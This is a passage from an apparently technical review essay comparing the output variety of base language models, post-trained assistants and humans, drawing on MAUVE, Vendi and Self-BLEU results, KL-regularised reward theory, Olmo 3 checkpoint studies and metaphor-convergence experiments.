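After post-training, the models' own replies became much more predictable to them than human replies, which is the pattern expected of a narrow model. The base models' own replies had 1.2 to 1.6 times the perplexity of human replies on Reddit, and 1.4 to 2.5 times on the two chatbot collections, although Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity. The higher perplexity suggests that the base models were too spread out, as Cao and colleagues found for longer texts. But part of the gap could exist because some of these conversations were in the training data, which would make the human replies unusually predictable.

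Even exactly equal perplexities would not prove that the distributions match. In the five-point survey example, a model that chose all five answers equally often would have a perplexity of 5 on both its own answers and people's, although people choose the middle answer four times as often as either extreme. Before chat assistants, *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compared a model's entropy with its loss to detect text that became less predictable as it went on. A good model must pass this test, but passing does not prove that a model is good.

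The perplexity of human replies is better evidence when taken alone. Because people's entropy is fixed, the rise in log loss after post-training equals the rise in KL divergence from people. For Qwen3 14B, the rise is ln(86.0/13.3), or about 1.87 nats per token, so the typical human token became about 6.5 times less probable. For Mistral Small, it is only 0.23, a factor of 1.25. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on the model. The Qwen3 figure may be inflated because the model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and human replies contain no such reasoning.

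### What MAUVE compares

Kang and colleagues next compared whole collections of replies using MAUVE, a measure from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021). Unlike a single perplexity figure, MAUVE accounts for both model text that people rarely write and human text that the model fails to produce.

To compute MAUVE, a program turns every human and model text into an embedding and groups all the embeddings into clusters. It then counts how the human texts (P) and the model texts (Q) are distributed over the clusters. Comparing P and Q directly could give an infinite KL divergence, since some clusters may contain texts from only one source. The program therefore compares each of them with a mixture

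R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

where λ lies between 0 and 1. KL(Q‖R) is large when the model often writes texts that people rarely write, and KL(P‖R) is large when the model misses texts that people write. The program converts each divergence to a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for no divergence, and plots the two numbers against each other for many values of λ. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, so it is 1 if the two distributions over clusters are identical. The table shows the range of scores for the six pairs of models with published results.

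| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

Most base models came close to the maximum score on the first three collections. They did much worse on the two collections in which people had a task to complete. Smaller samples may explain some of that drop, and comparing two groups of people in the same way would show how much.

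The high scores are weaker evidence of human variability than they seem, because MAUVE doesn't measure whether a reply fits its conversation. Kang and colleagues embedded the replies without their contexts and used one reply per context at a time. If all the human replies were shuffled among the conversations, the score would still be 1, though most replies would make no sense. A model that always gave the same sensible reply to a given context could also score close to 1. On MultiWOZ, the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.75, more than any base model, although its eight replies to the same context were very similar.

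The clusters also don't capture some differences in wording. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) tested MAUVE on altered texts and found that its clusters responded to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change. Such clusters may rank models well by quality without detecting a uniform style.

### Variety among replies to the same context

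Two further measures compare the eight replies to the same context with each other. Self-BLEU measures what share of each reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the other replies. It is near 0 when the replies share almost no wording and near 1 when they are almost identical. On Reddit, it was between 0.009 and 0.015 for the base models and between 0.05 and 0.31 for the post-trained ones.

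The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different replies from a table of the cosine similarities between their embeddings. The table's eigenvalues reflect how many independent directions the embeddings point in. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one. For two replies with similarity s, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is 2 for unrelated replies, 1 for identical ones, and about 1.75 for a pair with a similarity of 0.5.

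With eight replies, the highest possible score is 8. On Reddit, the base models scored 6.2 to 6.5 and the post-trained models 3.3 to 5.1. On MultiWOZ, where the situation limits what a person might sensibly say, the base models scored 4.9 to 5.1 and the post-trained models 2.3 to 3.9. The score fell after post-training for every pair of models on every collection. The pattern had an exception under self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. On WildChat, the post-trained Mistral Small had less overlap (0.06) than its base version (0.09).

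The assistants probably repeat themselves more than these measures suggest, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before measuring. If five of the eight replies were identical, only four remained to be compared.

These results are good evidence that post-training reduces variety, but they can't show whether the base models have as much variety as people. The data have only one human reply per context, so Self-BLEU and Vendi scores can't be calculated for people. A model that ignored the conversation and wrote about eight unrelated subjects would do very well on both measures. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes stray from the subject and lose track of a person's goals in long conversations. In one WildChat example, a person asked a chatbot whether it was GPT-4. The person's next message was "What version are you", while the base version of Mistral Small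 wrote "How can we make you the me?"

### A base model writes and an assistant chooses

To correct such lapses, Kang and colleagues combined the two kinds of model in what they call a tandem. A base model writes several candidate replies, and a post-trained model picks one. The post-trained model must copy its choice exactly, so it can reject a reply that doesn't fit but can't rewrite it in its own style. The table compares the base version of Mistral Small on its own with the same base model when the post-trained Qwen3 14B picked from its replies.

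| | MAUVE, alone | MAUVE, with selection | Vendi score, alone | Vendi score, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Selection preserved much more variety than having the assistant write the replies, but it always reduced the Vendi score. The clear improvement in MAUVE on MultiWOZ depended on which model wrote the candidates. When the base version of Qwen3 14B wrote them, selection lowered the MAUVE score on MultiWOZ from 0.71 to 0.40.

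Other evidence from MultiWOZ is more favorable. Kang and colleagues labeled each message by its function, such as giving information or making a request, and measured how far each model's distribution of functions was from people's. For Mistral Small, selection reduced this distance from 0.18 to 0.09 for single messages and from 0.33 to 0.28 for sequences of three turns. Post-training alone did not always increase the distance, and for Qwen2.5 14B it reduced the single-message distance from 0.18 to 0.12. Two random halves of the human conversations were still closer to each other than any model's conversations were to the human ones.

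How the assistant chooses among the base model's replies affects how much of their variety remains. Suppose one kind of reply makes up a tenth of the base model's output and the assistant always prefers it. With eight candidates, at least one will be of that kind 57 percent of the time, so the assistant will choose that kind more often than not. In another version of the tandem, the assistant takes the first candidate that meets a list of criteria. If it applies them consistently, acceptable replies mostly keep their original proportions relative to each other.

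### An earlier test with several human outputs

Unlike these comparisons, the 2023 study by Giulianelli and colleagues has several human outputs for the same input. It covered 500 sentences for translation, 2,000 for simplification, 759 story prompts and 1,028 short dialogues. For each input, the researchers compared up to ten human outputs (five for dialogue) with ten samples from a model. They measured the average distance between two model outputs and subtracted the average distance between two human outputs. In the table, a negative value means that the model's outputs varied less than the human ones, and a positive value means that they varied more.

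| | Model | Words | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | OpusMT | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Simplification | Flan-T5 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Stories | GPT-2 | 0.00 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Dialogue | DialoGPT | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.06 |

The human replies were probably more varied than usual, because two or three people wrote all the replies to each dialogue, often several each, and had instructions to avoid short, generic ones. The comparison may therefore understate how much more the dialogue model's replies vary than human replies do.

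On average, GPT-2's stories varied about as much as people's in wording and meaning, but too much in grammar. Averaging obscures errors on individual prompts. When Giulianelli and colleagues compared whole distributions of distances instead of averages, GPT-2 differed from people about two to three and a half times as much as two groups of people differed from each other. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 made the match worse on all three measures, while the common truncation rules changed it little.

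These models are very old by current standards, and each was trained or adapted for its task, so we can infer little from them about how varied a current base model's output is. But OpusMT, which had learned only to translate, is an example of a model whose output varies too little even without assistant training.

### Other comparisons of base models and assistants

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested the effect of post-training on a much larger scale. They assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured the probability that models assigned to each one. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations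 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

Post-training changed which answers the models favored, so narrower answers alone do not explain the effect. Binz and colleagues found that the models' most probable answers matched people's less often after post-training. If post-training had only sharpened the distributions, those answers would have stayed the same. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics made almost no difference.

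A base model's replies can be closer to human replies than an assistant's are and still be easy to tell from them. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained classifiers to distinguish the replies from human messages. Base models were generally the hardest to detect, but even with the best prompts, the classifiers were right about 75 to 85 percent of the time. With equal numbers of human and model texts, an accuracy of a implies a total variation distance (TVD) of at least 2a − 1, or about 0.5 to 0.7 here. A distance that large is hard to reconcile with base models reproducing the human distribution.

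However, the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The models had to write one sentence at a temperature of 0.8, while the human messages came from other conversations and were not limited to one sentence. A classifier could therefore tell them apart by length and topic.

The prompt also matters for assistants. Adding ten of a user's earlier replies lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. A description of the user's personality had little effect. Instruction-tuned models improved the most with fuller prompts, so the results Kang and colleagues got with brief instructions probably understate how well assistants can imitate people. But the replies that were hardest to detect were less similar in meaning to what the person had written.

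Newer assistants are still unconvincing when they play the user. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 goals to pursue in conversation with a chatbot. A conversation counted as natural if at least one of three detectors rated it more likely human than not. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol met this standard in 10.2 percent of conversations and Kimi-K2.6 in 4.9 percent. A small model fine-tuned on real users' messages met it in 68 percent but conveyed only 76 percent of the information in its goals, compared with 96 percent for people. The study did not test base models.

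Two other studies offer similar evidence. In a small experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was only slightly closer to real users than the post-trained version was (divergences of 0.56 and 0.61). *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users' conversations varied more between subject areas than simulated users' did, and that only real users raised topics such as abortion and immigration.

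### Whether an assistant should vary as people do

Developers don't usually want an assistant to reply as a random person would. Kang and colleagues point out that post-training aims for predictability and consistency, so that the same request gets much the same answer in the same voice. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, whereas a model that matched people on a reasoning problem would make the same mistakes as often as they do. Giulianelli and colleagues add that in some applications the desirable amount of variation can differ from the human amount.

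The same consistency is a defect in a simulated user. Gul and colleagues warn that results from tests with unrealistic users may not hold for real ones. Kang and colleagues warn that, during training, a chatbot that can recognize simulated users may learn to serve only them better. A realistic simulation also has to include ignorance and mistakes. Even base models, which reproduce many typical human errors, usually make them less often than people do, and they can't easily write as if they lacked information they have.

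Judging replies one at a time can hide this lack of variability. If a judge compares a person's reply with a model's and picks the more human-sounding one, the model does best by always giving the reply that sounds most human. Kang and colleagues discuss a test in which judges took a GPT model for the person 70 percent of the time. They argue that judges would choose a model only half the time if its replies had the same distribution as people's, because people often write things that sound unusual.

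Consistency does not justify every kind of narrowness in an assistant. An assistant can give everyone the same facts in the same tone and still offer different people different metaphors. Users lose variety if everyone who asks for an original metaphor for time gets a river, whereas they lose nothing by all getting the same correct date.

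## The training stages at which variety is lost

Replies become less varied somewhere in post-training, but comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show at which stage, because the assistant has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The remedy depends on the stage. If a reward favors the same few answers, developers can change it, and if the fine-tuning examples are too similar, they can collect more varied ones. If the base model already preferred those answers, both changes may do little.

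### The optimum of reward training

Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model it started from, the reference model. For a prompt x, it looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximizes

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward for an answer, π_ref is the reference model's distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

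where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The last term doesn't depend on π, and the first is largest when π equals π*. DPO aims for the same distribution without a separate reward model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is a very weak guarantee. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, a β of 0.1 makes the better one about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as the other, so the model would practically never produce the second answer.

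At the optimum, answers with equal rewards have the same exponential factor, so the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose a base model produces three equally good answers in the same 5:3:2 ratio as human writers. Training with a reward that scores them equally would remove bad answers and preserve this ratio. So if reward training makes a model's good answers less varied, either the reward is uneven or training doesn't reach the optimum.

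### Raters who prefer typical text

One source of unevenness may be the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily read text as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also introduces a prompting method, argue that raters therefore favor typical text even when it is no better. They model the reward as

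r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias towards typical text. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

The bias therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability toward whichever of the three equally good answers was already most likely.

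| α/β | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

With α/β = 1, the formula squares each probability and rescales, just as a temperature of 0.5 would. But the formula sharpens the distribution over whole answers, while temperature acts on one token at a time. Doubling the temperature would exactly undo the change only if each answer were a single token. Because β is in the denominator, even a slight bias has a large effect when the penalty is weak.

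*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the paper found that the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

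These results are good evidence that α is positive, but part of the effect may reflect real quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the clearer one. The estimates also use the likelihood per token and one particular rating scale, so they can't simply be inserted into the formula to predict how much a model will narrow. If the bias is real, collecting more preference data won't remove it, because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfectly estimated reward would contain the raters' preference for conventional answers.

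### Whether the penalty protects variety

The penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty helps to define the target distribution in reward training. The number of peaks in the target depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of reward differences relative to differences in the reference probabilities. They therefore argue that reward training doesn't fit the common view that minimizing the reverse divergence makes a model settle on one peak of a distribution, while minimizing the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), makes it cover all of them.

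Suppose one correct answer is 100 times as likely as another in the reference model. If rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, both answers earn the same reward, and the optimum keeps the ratio at 100 to 1 for any value of β. To become equally likely, the rarer answer would need a reward higher by β ln 100, or about 4.6β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to specify a target with a single peak.

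GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which adjusts the rewards so that the target distribution gives high probability to all the good answers. In their experiments, this improved both quality and variety. However, the target can be more spread out than human answers, because people don't use all good answers equally often.

After reinforcement learning, a model often succeeds more often on a single attempt but less often over several. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead attributes this to the reverse KL divergence itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing the average reward, which favors a few outcomes even when many are about equally good. The penalty only counteracts this effect, so developers have to tune its strength carefully. The paper proposes dividing each reward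 by the probability of the outcome, which gives rare successes a larger reward. Outcomes then become likely in proportion to their original rewards, so equally good answers become equally common.

These arguments apply to ideal optima. Real training stops before reaching them, and supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so only measurements can show how much variety each stage removes.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

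*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints, or saved copies, of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a checkpoint after each training stage. The checkpoints had 7 billion parameters and were tested on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, programming and contested topics. Each gave 16 answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The main measure of variety was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

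Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three groups: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Think and Instruct each have one checkpoint after SFT, one after DPO and one after reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The table gives changes in variety as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

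| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the example answers each was trained on. Think's 2.3 million examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's 2.2 million came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. If the two source models write with little variety, a model that learns to imitate them well will too.

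The two rows are not fully independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint that had already gone through SFT. That checkpoint had lost 62 percent of its variety, and training on Instruct's examples made it more varied, reducing the loss to 38 percent. This fits the finding of Skobelev and colleagues that fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model and can either raise or lower its variety towards that of the examples. But Instruct's examples differed in format and content as well as in the number of sources, and nobody varied the number of sources alone.

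The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Think, SFT | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −65 | −11 |
| Users' requests (WildBench) | −52 | −61 | −2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −20 | −53 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −8 | −48 |

On the three more open-ended tasks, SFT removed far more variety than DPO did in both Think and Instruct. DPO's large average effect on Instruct comes mostly from summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting program output. In this family, the kind of variety that people show in stories and opinions was therefore lost mainly during SFT. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, the largest shift towards shared answers also came during SFT.

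The 93 percent for RL-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models changed little in other ways too. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's, and a language model judge rated them better only about half the time. None of the rewards concerned creative writing. Some did target school mathematics, where the RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think.

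A reward could remove a lot of variety on tasks where it applied directly. In Instruct, the final stage removed variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's on the same mathematics problems. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so these results do not test the formula for the optimum.

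All the percentages are relative to the base model, and the study has no human answers for comparison. Base models often spread their probability too widely, so losing some variety could bring a model closer to human variability. The low temperature may have reduced this excess, but only slightly, since the base model's variety was just 11 percent lower than at its recommended settings.

### Results from other model families

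Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety using a base model's predictions instead of embeddings. The model reads ten answers to a prompt in sequence, and the answers count as varied if the last is still hard to predict after the other nine. Random text would also be hard to predict, so they multiply the score by a measure of how plausible each answer is on its own. In OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the same family, this score fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning.

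Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to DPO instead. Liu counted the questions on which all ten of a model's answers fell into a single cluster. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, this happened on none of the questions before post-training, 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO. This measure would miss a fall from ten clusters to three, so SFT may have removed more variety than these figures show.

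Liu also found that the share depends on the training recipe. It was 0.5 percent for Tülu 3, although that model had also gone through DPO. For Qwen3 14B, it was 1.0 percent in the base version and 28.5 percent in the assistant version. The share also depends heavily on the clustering method. In Liu's main test, it was 40 percent when clusters were based on shared word pairs and 79 percent when they were based on embeddings.

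### Varied wording and similar meaning

A model's wording can become more varied while its ideas become more alike. On the story prompts, the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the final Think model, but a measure of distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This measure is the number of different sequences of one to five tokens in all 16 stories, divided by the number expected for that amount of text.

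Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast to paraphrase. "Time is a river that carries us along" and "The years flow past like water" express much the same idea in different words. Part of the rise may also come from less repetition within stories, because the measure pools all the text. Base models can fall into loops at low temperatures, and a story that repeats one sentence lowers the count even if it is unlike every other story.

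Measures that compare answers only with one another don't show the same rise, at least after SFT. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, the overlap in wording between answers from Olmo 3 7B, measured by Self-BLEU, rose from 0.47 after SFT to 0.53 after reinforcement learning. The test used the 100 open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind study. It had no figure for the base model, so it doesn't rule out a large change during SFT.

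Embedding distance can also miss disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to check whether sentences in one answer implied or contradicted sentences in another. On their scale, 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 is neutral, and higher values mean contradictions outweigh agreement. On contested topics, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, despite their similar embeddings. Think may have kept different viewpoints or may have been inconsistent, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

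### Whether written reasoning causes the loss

Think's reasoning could make its answers similar, for example by always arriving at the same plan. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once. They conclude that removing the reasoning restores no variety and that the loss is in the model's weights.

For most tasks, their figures support this. The distance between answers rose only from 0.09 to 0.10 on contested topics and from 0.20 to 0.25 on stories. Summaries are an exception, which the conclusion leaves out. The distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts and rose from 0.09 to 0.22 for those of news articles. The summaries also became much worse. For news, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary 98 percent of the time with reasoning and 50 percent without it. The added variety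 may therefore consist mostly of faults.

### Losing wrong answers and losing good ones

An answer can be wrong in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually seem less varied. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the embedding distances on tasks with checkable results, first for all answers and then for correct ones only.

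| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Think, all | Think, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 |

On the mathematics problems, the distance fell by 0.121 for all answers and by 0.085 for correct ones, so about 70 percent of the loss remains when wrong answers are excluded. The same calculation gives about 95 percent for the instructions and 65 percent for the programs. Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares: 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 83 percent for the instructions and 38 percent for the programs. Both sets of figures rank the tasks in the same order, so the ranking is more certain than the exact shares.

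On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, less than 10 percent of the loss of variety remained among correct answers. That estimate rests on few problems, because the base model solved only 14 percent of them even with 16 attempts. Comparing correct answers requires at least two per problem, so a weak model's figure comes mainly from the problems that are easiest for it. Those problems may allow less variety than the others, in which case the comparison understates the loss of variety among correct answers.

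Narrowing also reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and choosing the most common one, because repeated answers add little new information. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both about 49 percent accurate. Choosing the most common of 16 answers added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied, and 7 points for Think.

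*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) argues that variety is of little practical use unless the answers are good. It proposes "effective semantic diversity", which measures the variety among answers that reach a quality threshold. Models trained with preference optimization or reinforcement learning often had less variety overall than base models and models trained only with SFT, but they scored higher on this measure.

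This is compatible with narrowing among correct answers, because a model that gives more good answers can offer more good ideas even if its answers repeat each other more often. Suppose a base model gives ten answers with eight different ideas, but only two are usable. An assistant that gives ten good answers with four different ideas offers twice as many usable ideas. Real models can differ this much. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per request from two versions of Llama 3 8B. On average, the base version's answers fell into 8.1 groups with different meanings, and the assistant's fell into 2.6. A reward model scored the base version's answers at 1.28 and the assistant's at 7.62.

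The assistant may therefore offer more variety to someone looking for ideas, even though losing the poor answers can make its variability less like that of human writing.

### Thirty examples that teach only a format

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West argue that base models already prefer particular answers, and that post-training reveals and strengthens those preferences rather than creating the narrowness. They first measured how similar 50 answers to each Artificial Hivemind request were at successive training stages.

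| Average similarity after | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The claim that answers were already very similar after SFT and that later stages added little fits Olmo 3 well, but Tülu 3 less so. For the smaller Tülu model, DPO reduced the distance between answers by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198. The requests with the most similar answers were largely the same after every stage, so the later stages mostly raised similarity overall.

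To find out what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary instructions and answers without metaphors, plus 30 requests for metaphors whose answers all had the form "[topic] is a [comparison]". None of these 30 examples used the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the comparisons they expected for them. The examples could therefore teach the model how to present a metaphor, but not to compare time to a river.

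The fine-tuned model still used certain comparisons often. In a version of the experiment that adjusted all the model's weights, 57 percent of its metaphors for time compared it to a river, and 79 percent of its metaphors for nostalgia compared it to a photograph. The pattern was weaker for language, which the model compared to a map 31 percent of the time, and for doubt, which it compared to a shadow 20 percent of the time. The fine-tuning examples contained no such comparisons, so the pattern almost certainly came from pretraining.

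### Adding plausible and implausible metaphors

Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each of the five topics, using the same request they would later use to test the model. In separate runs, they chose the model's most common comparison, its second most common, its sixth most common, or an implausible one involving food. One food metaphor began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". These runs trained only a small set of additional weights.

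| Comparison added once per topic | How often the model then used it |
|---|---|
| Most common | 48–92% |
| Sixth most common | 1–12% |
| Food | Not adopted for any topic |

A single example thus had a large effect only when it matched a preference the model already had. The researchers conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a shared answer but can't introduce one. But the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when it appeared five to seven times in the training data, which is less than 1 percent of the roughly 1,000 examples. Commercial datasets contain millions of examples and may well repeat an unusual phrase or idea often enough for a model to adopt it. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, since models also converge on many answers that never occur in their post-training data.

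This conclusion leaves out another effect of the food metaphors. The model didn't adopt them, but it used its most common comparisons less often. The average share of the most common comparison fell from 39 to 32 percent in the main experiment, and from 43 to 26 percent in the version that adjusted all the weights. In that version, photographs fell from 79 to 32 percent of the nostalgia metaphors. A few unconventional examples may therefore make a model's writing more varied without teaching it the ideas in them.

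### Prompting an untuned model to sound like an assistant

If the favorites come from pretraining, we should be able to bring them out without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and sampled 100 continuations. These were fairly varied and included comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening to make it resemble an assistant's reply. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic when this text was added.

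| | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

A base model can therefore be about as narrow as an assistant, at least on time. The other topics were much less concentrated. The contrast with the plain opening is also somewhat uncertain, because the continuations varied so much in form that the program often couldn't identify the comparison, and some of the apparent variety may come from those failures.

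The example metaphors in the prompt strongly affected the result. When the prompt listed three well-known metaphors about other topics, Llama compared time to a river in 82 percent of cases and to a thief in 17 percent. When the three metaphors were sensible but less conventional, the share of river comparisons fell to 27 percent, and 71 percent of the answers used one of 26 other comparisons.

### Creating narrowness or revealing it

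These results fit the argument of Kang and colleagues that a base model contains a mixture of writers. A prompt with a list of clichés or an assistant's polite opening makes writers of conventional metaphors more probable, while a list of unusual metaphors makes inventive writers more probable. A base model's output can therefore vary little within one of these contexts but widely across them. Post-training then makes the assistant the default writer for every request. The assistant's usual answers may come from pretraining, but the user now gets them without asking for that style.

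The formula for typicality bias also implies that if all answers are equally good, the base model's most likely answer stays the most likely, because raising probabilities to a higher power widens the gaps between them without changing their order. But post-training doesn't always preserve the most likely answer. The base version of Olmo 3 7B mostly compared time to a thief, whereas the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its later stages all compare time to a river. This is weak evidence, because the requests were worded differently and only one answer is printed per stage. However, the researchers also found that fine-tuning Llama could change its most common comparison, and they suggest that a base model has several preferences from which post-training selects.

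When a base model continues "Sure! Happy to help." with a cliché, it may be reproducing the narrowness of earlier assistants, because web text collected since late 2022 contains many chatbot replies. In that case, the post-training of those assistants would be the original cause. Fortier and colleagues note that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to give similar answers, and suggest that its pretraining data may have included more instruction-like text. They didn't analyze the pretraining data in detail, but a preliminary check found that how often a comparison appears there doesn't by itself predict whether a model will favor it. Running the same prompts on a base model such as Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT, would help to show whether chatbot text is the source of the clichés.

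It is also unclear how much of this counts as narrowness, because there are no human answers to compare it with. If 87 percent of people also completed "time is a" with "river", Llama's answers would match theirs. There are only five topics, and time is an extreme case among them, as it was in the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from assistants.

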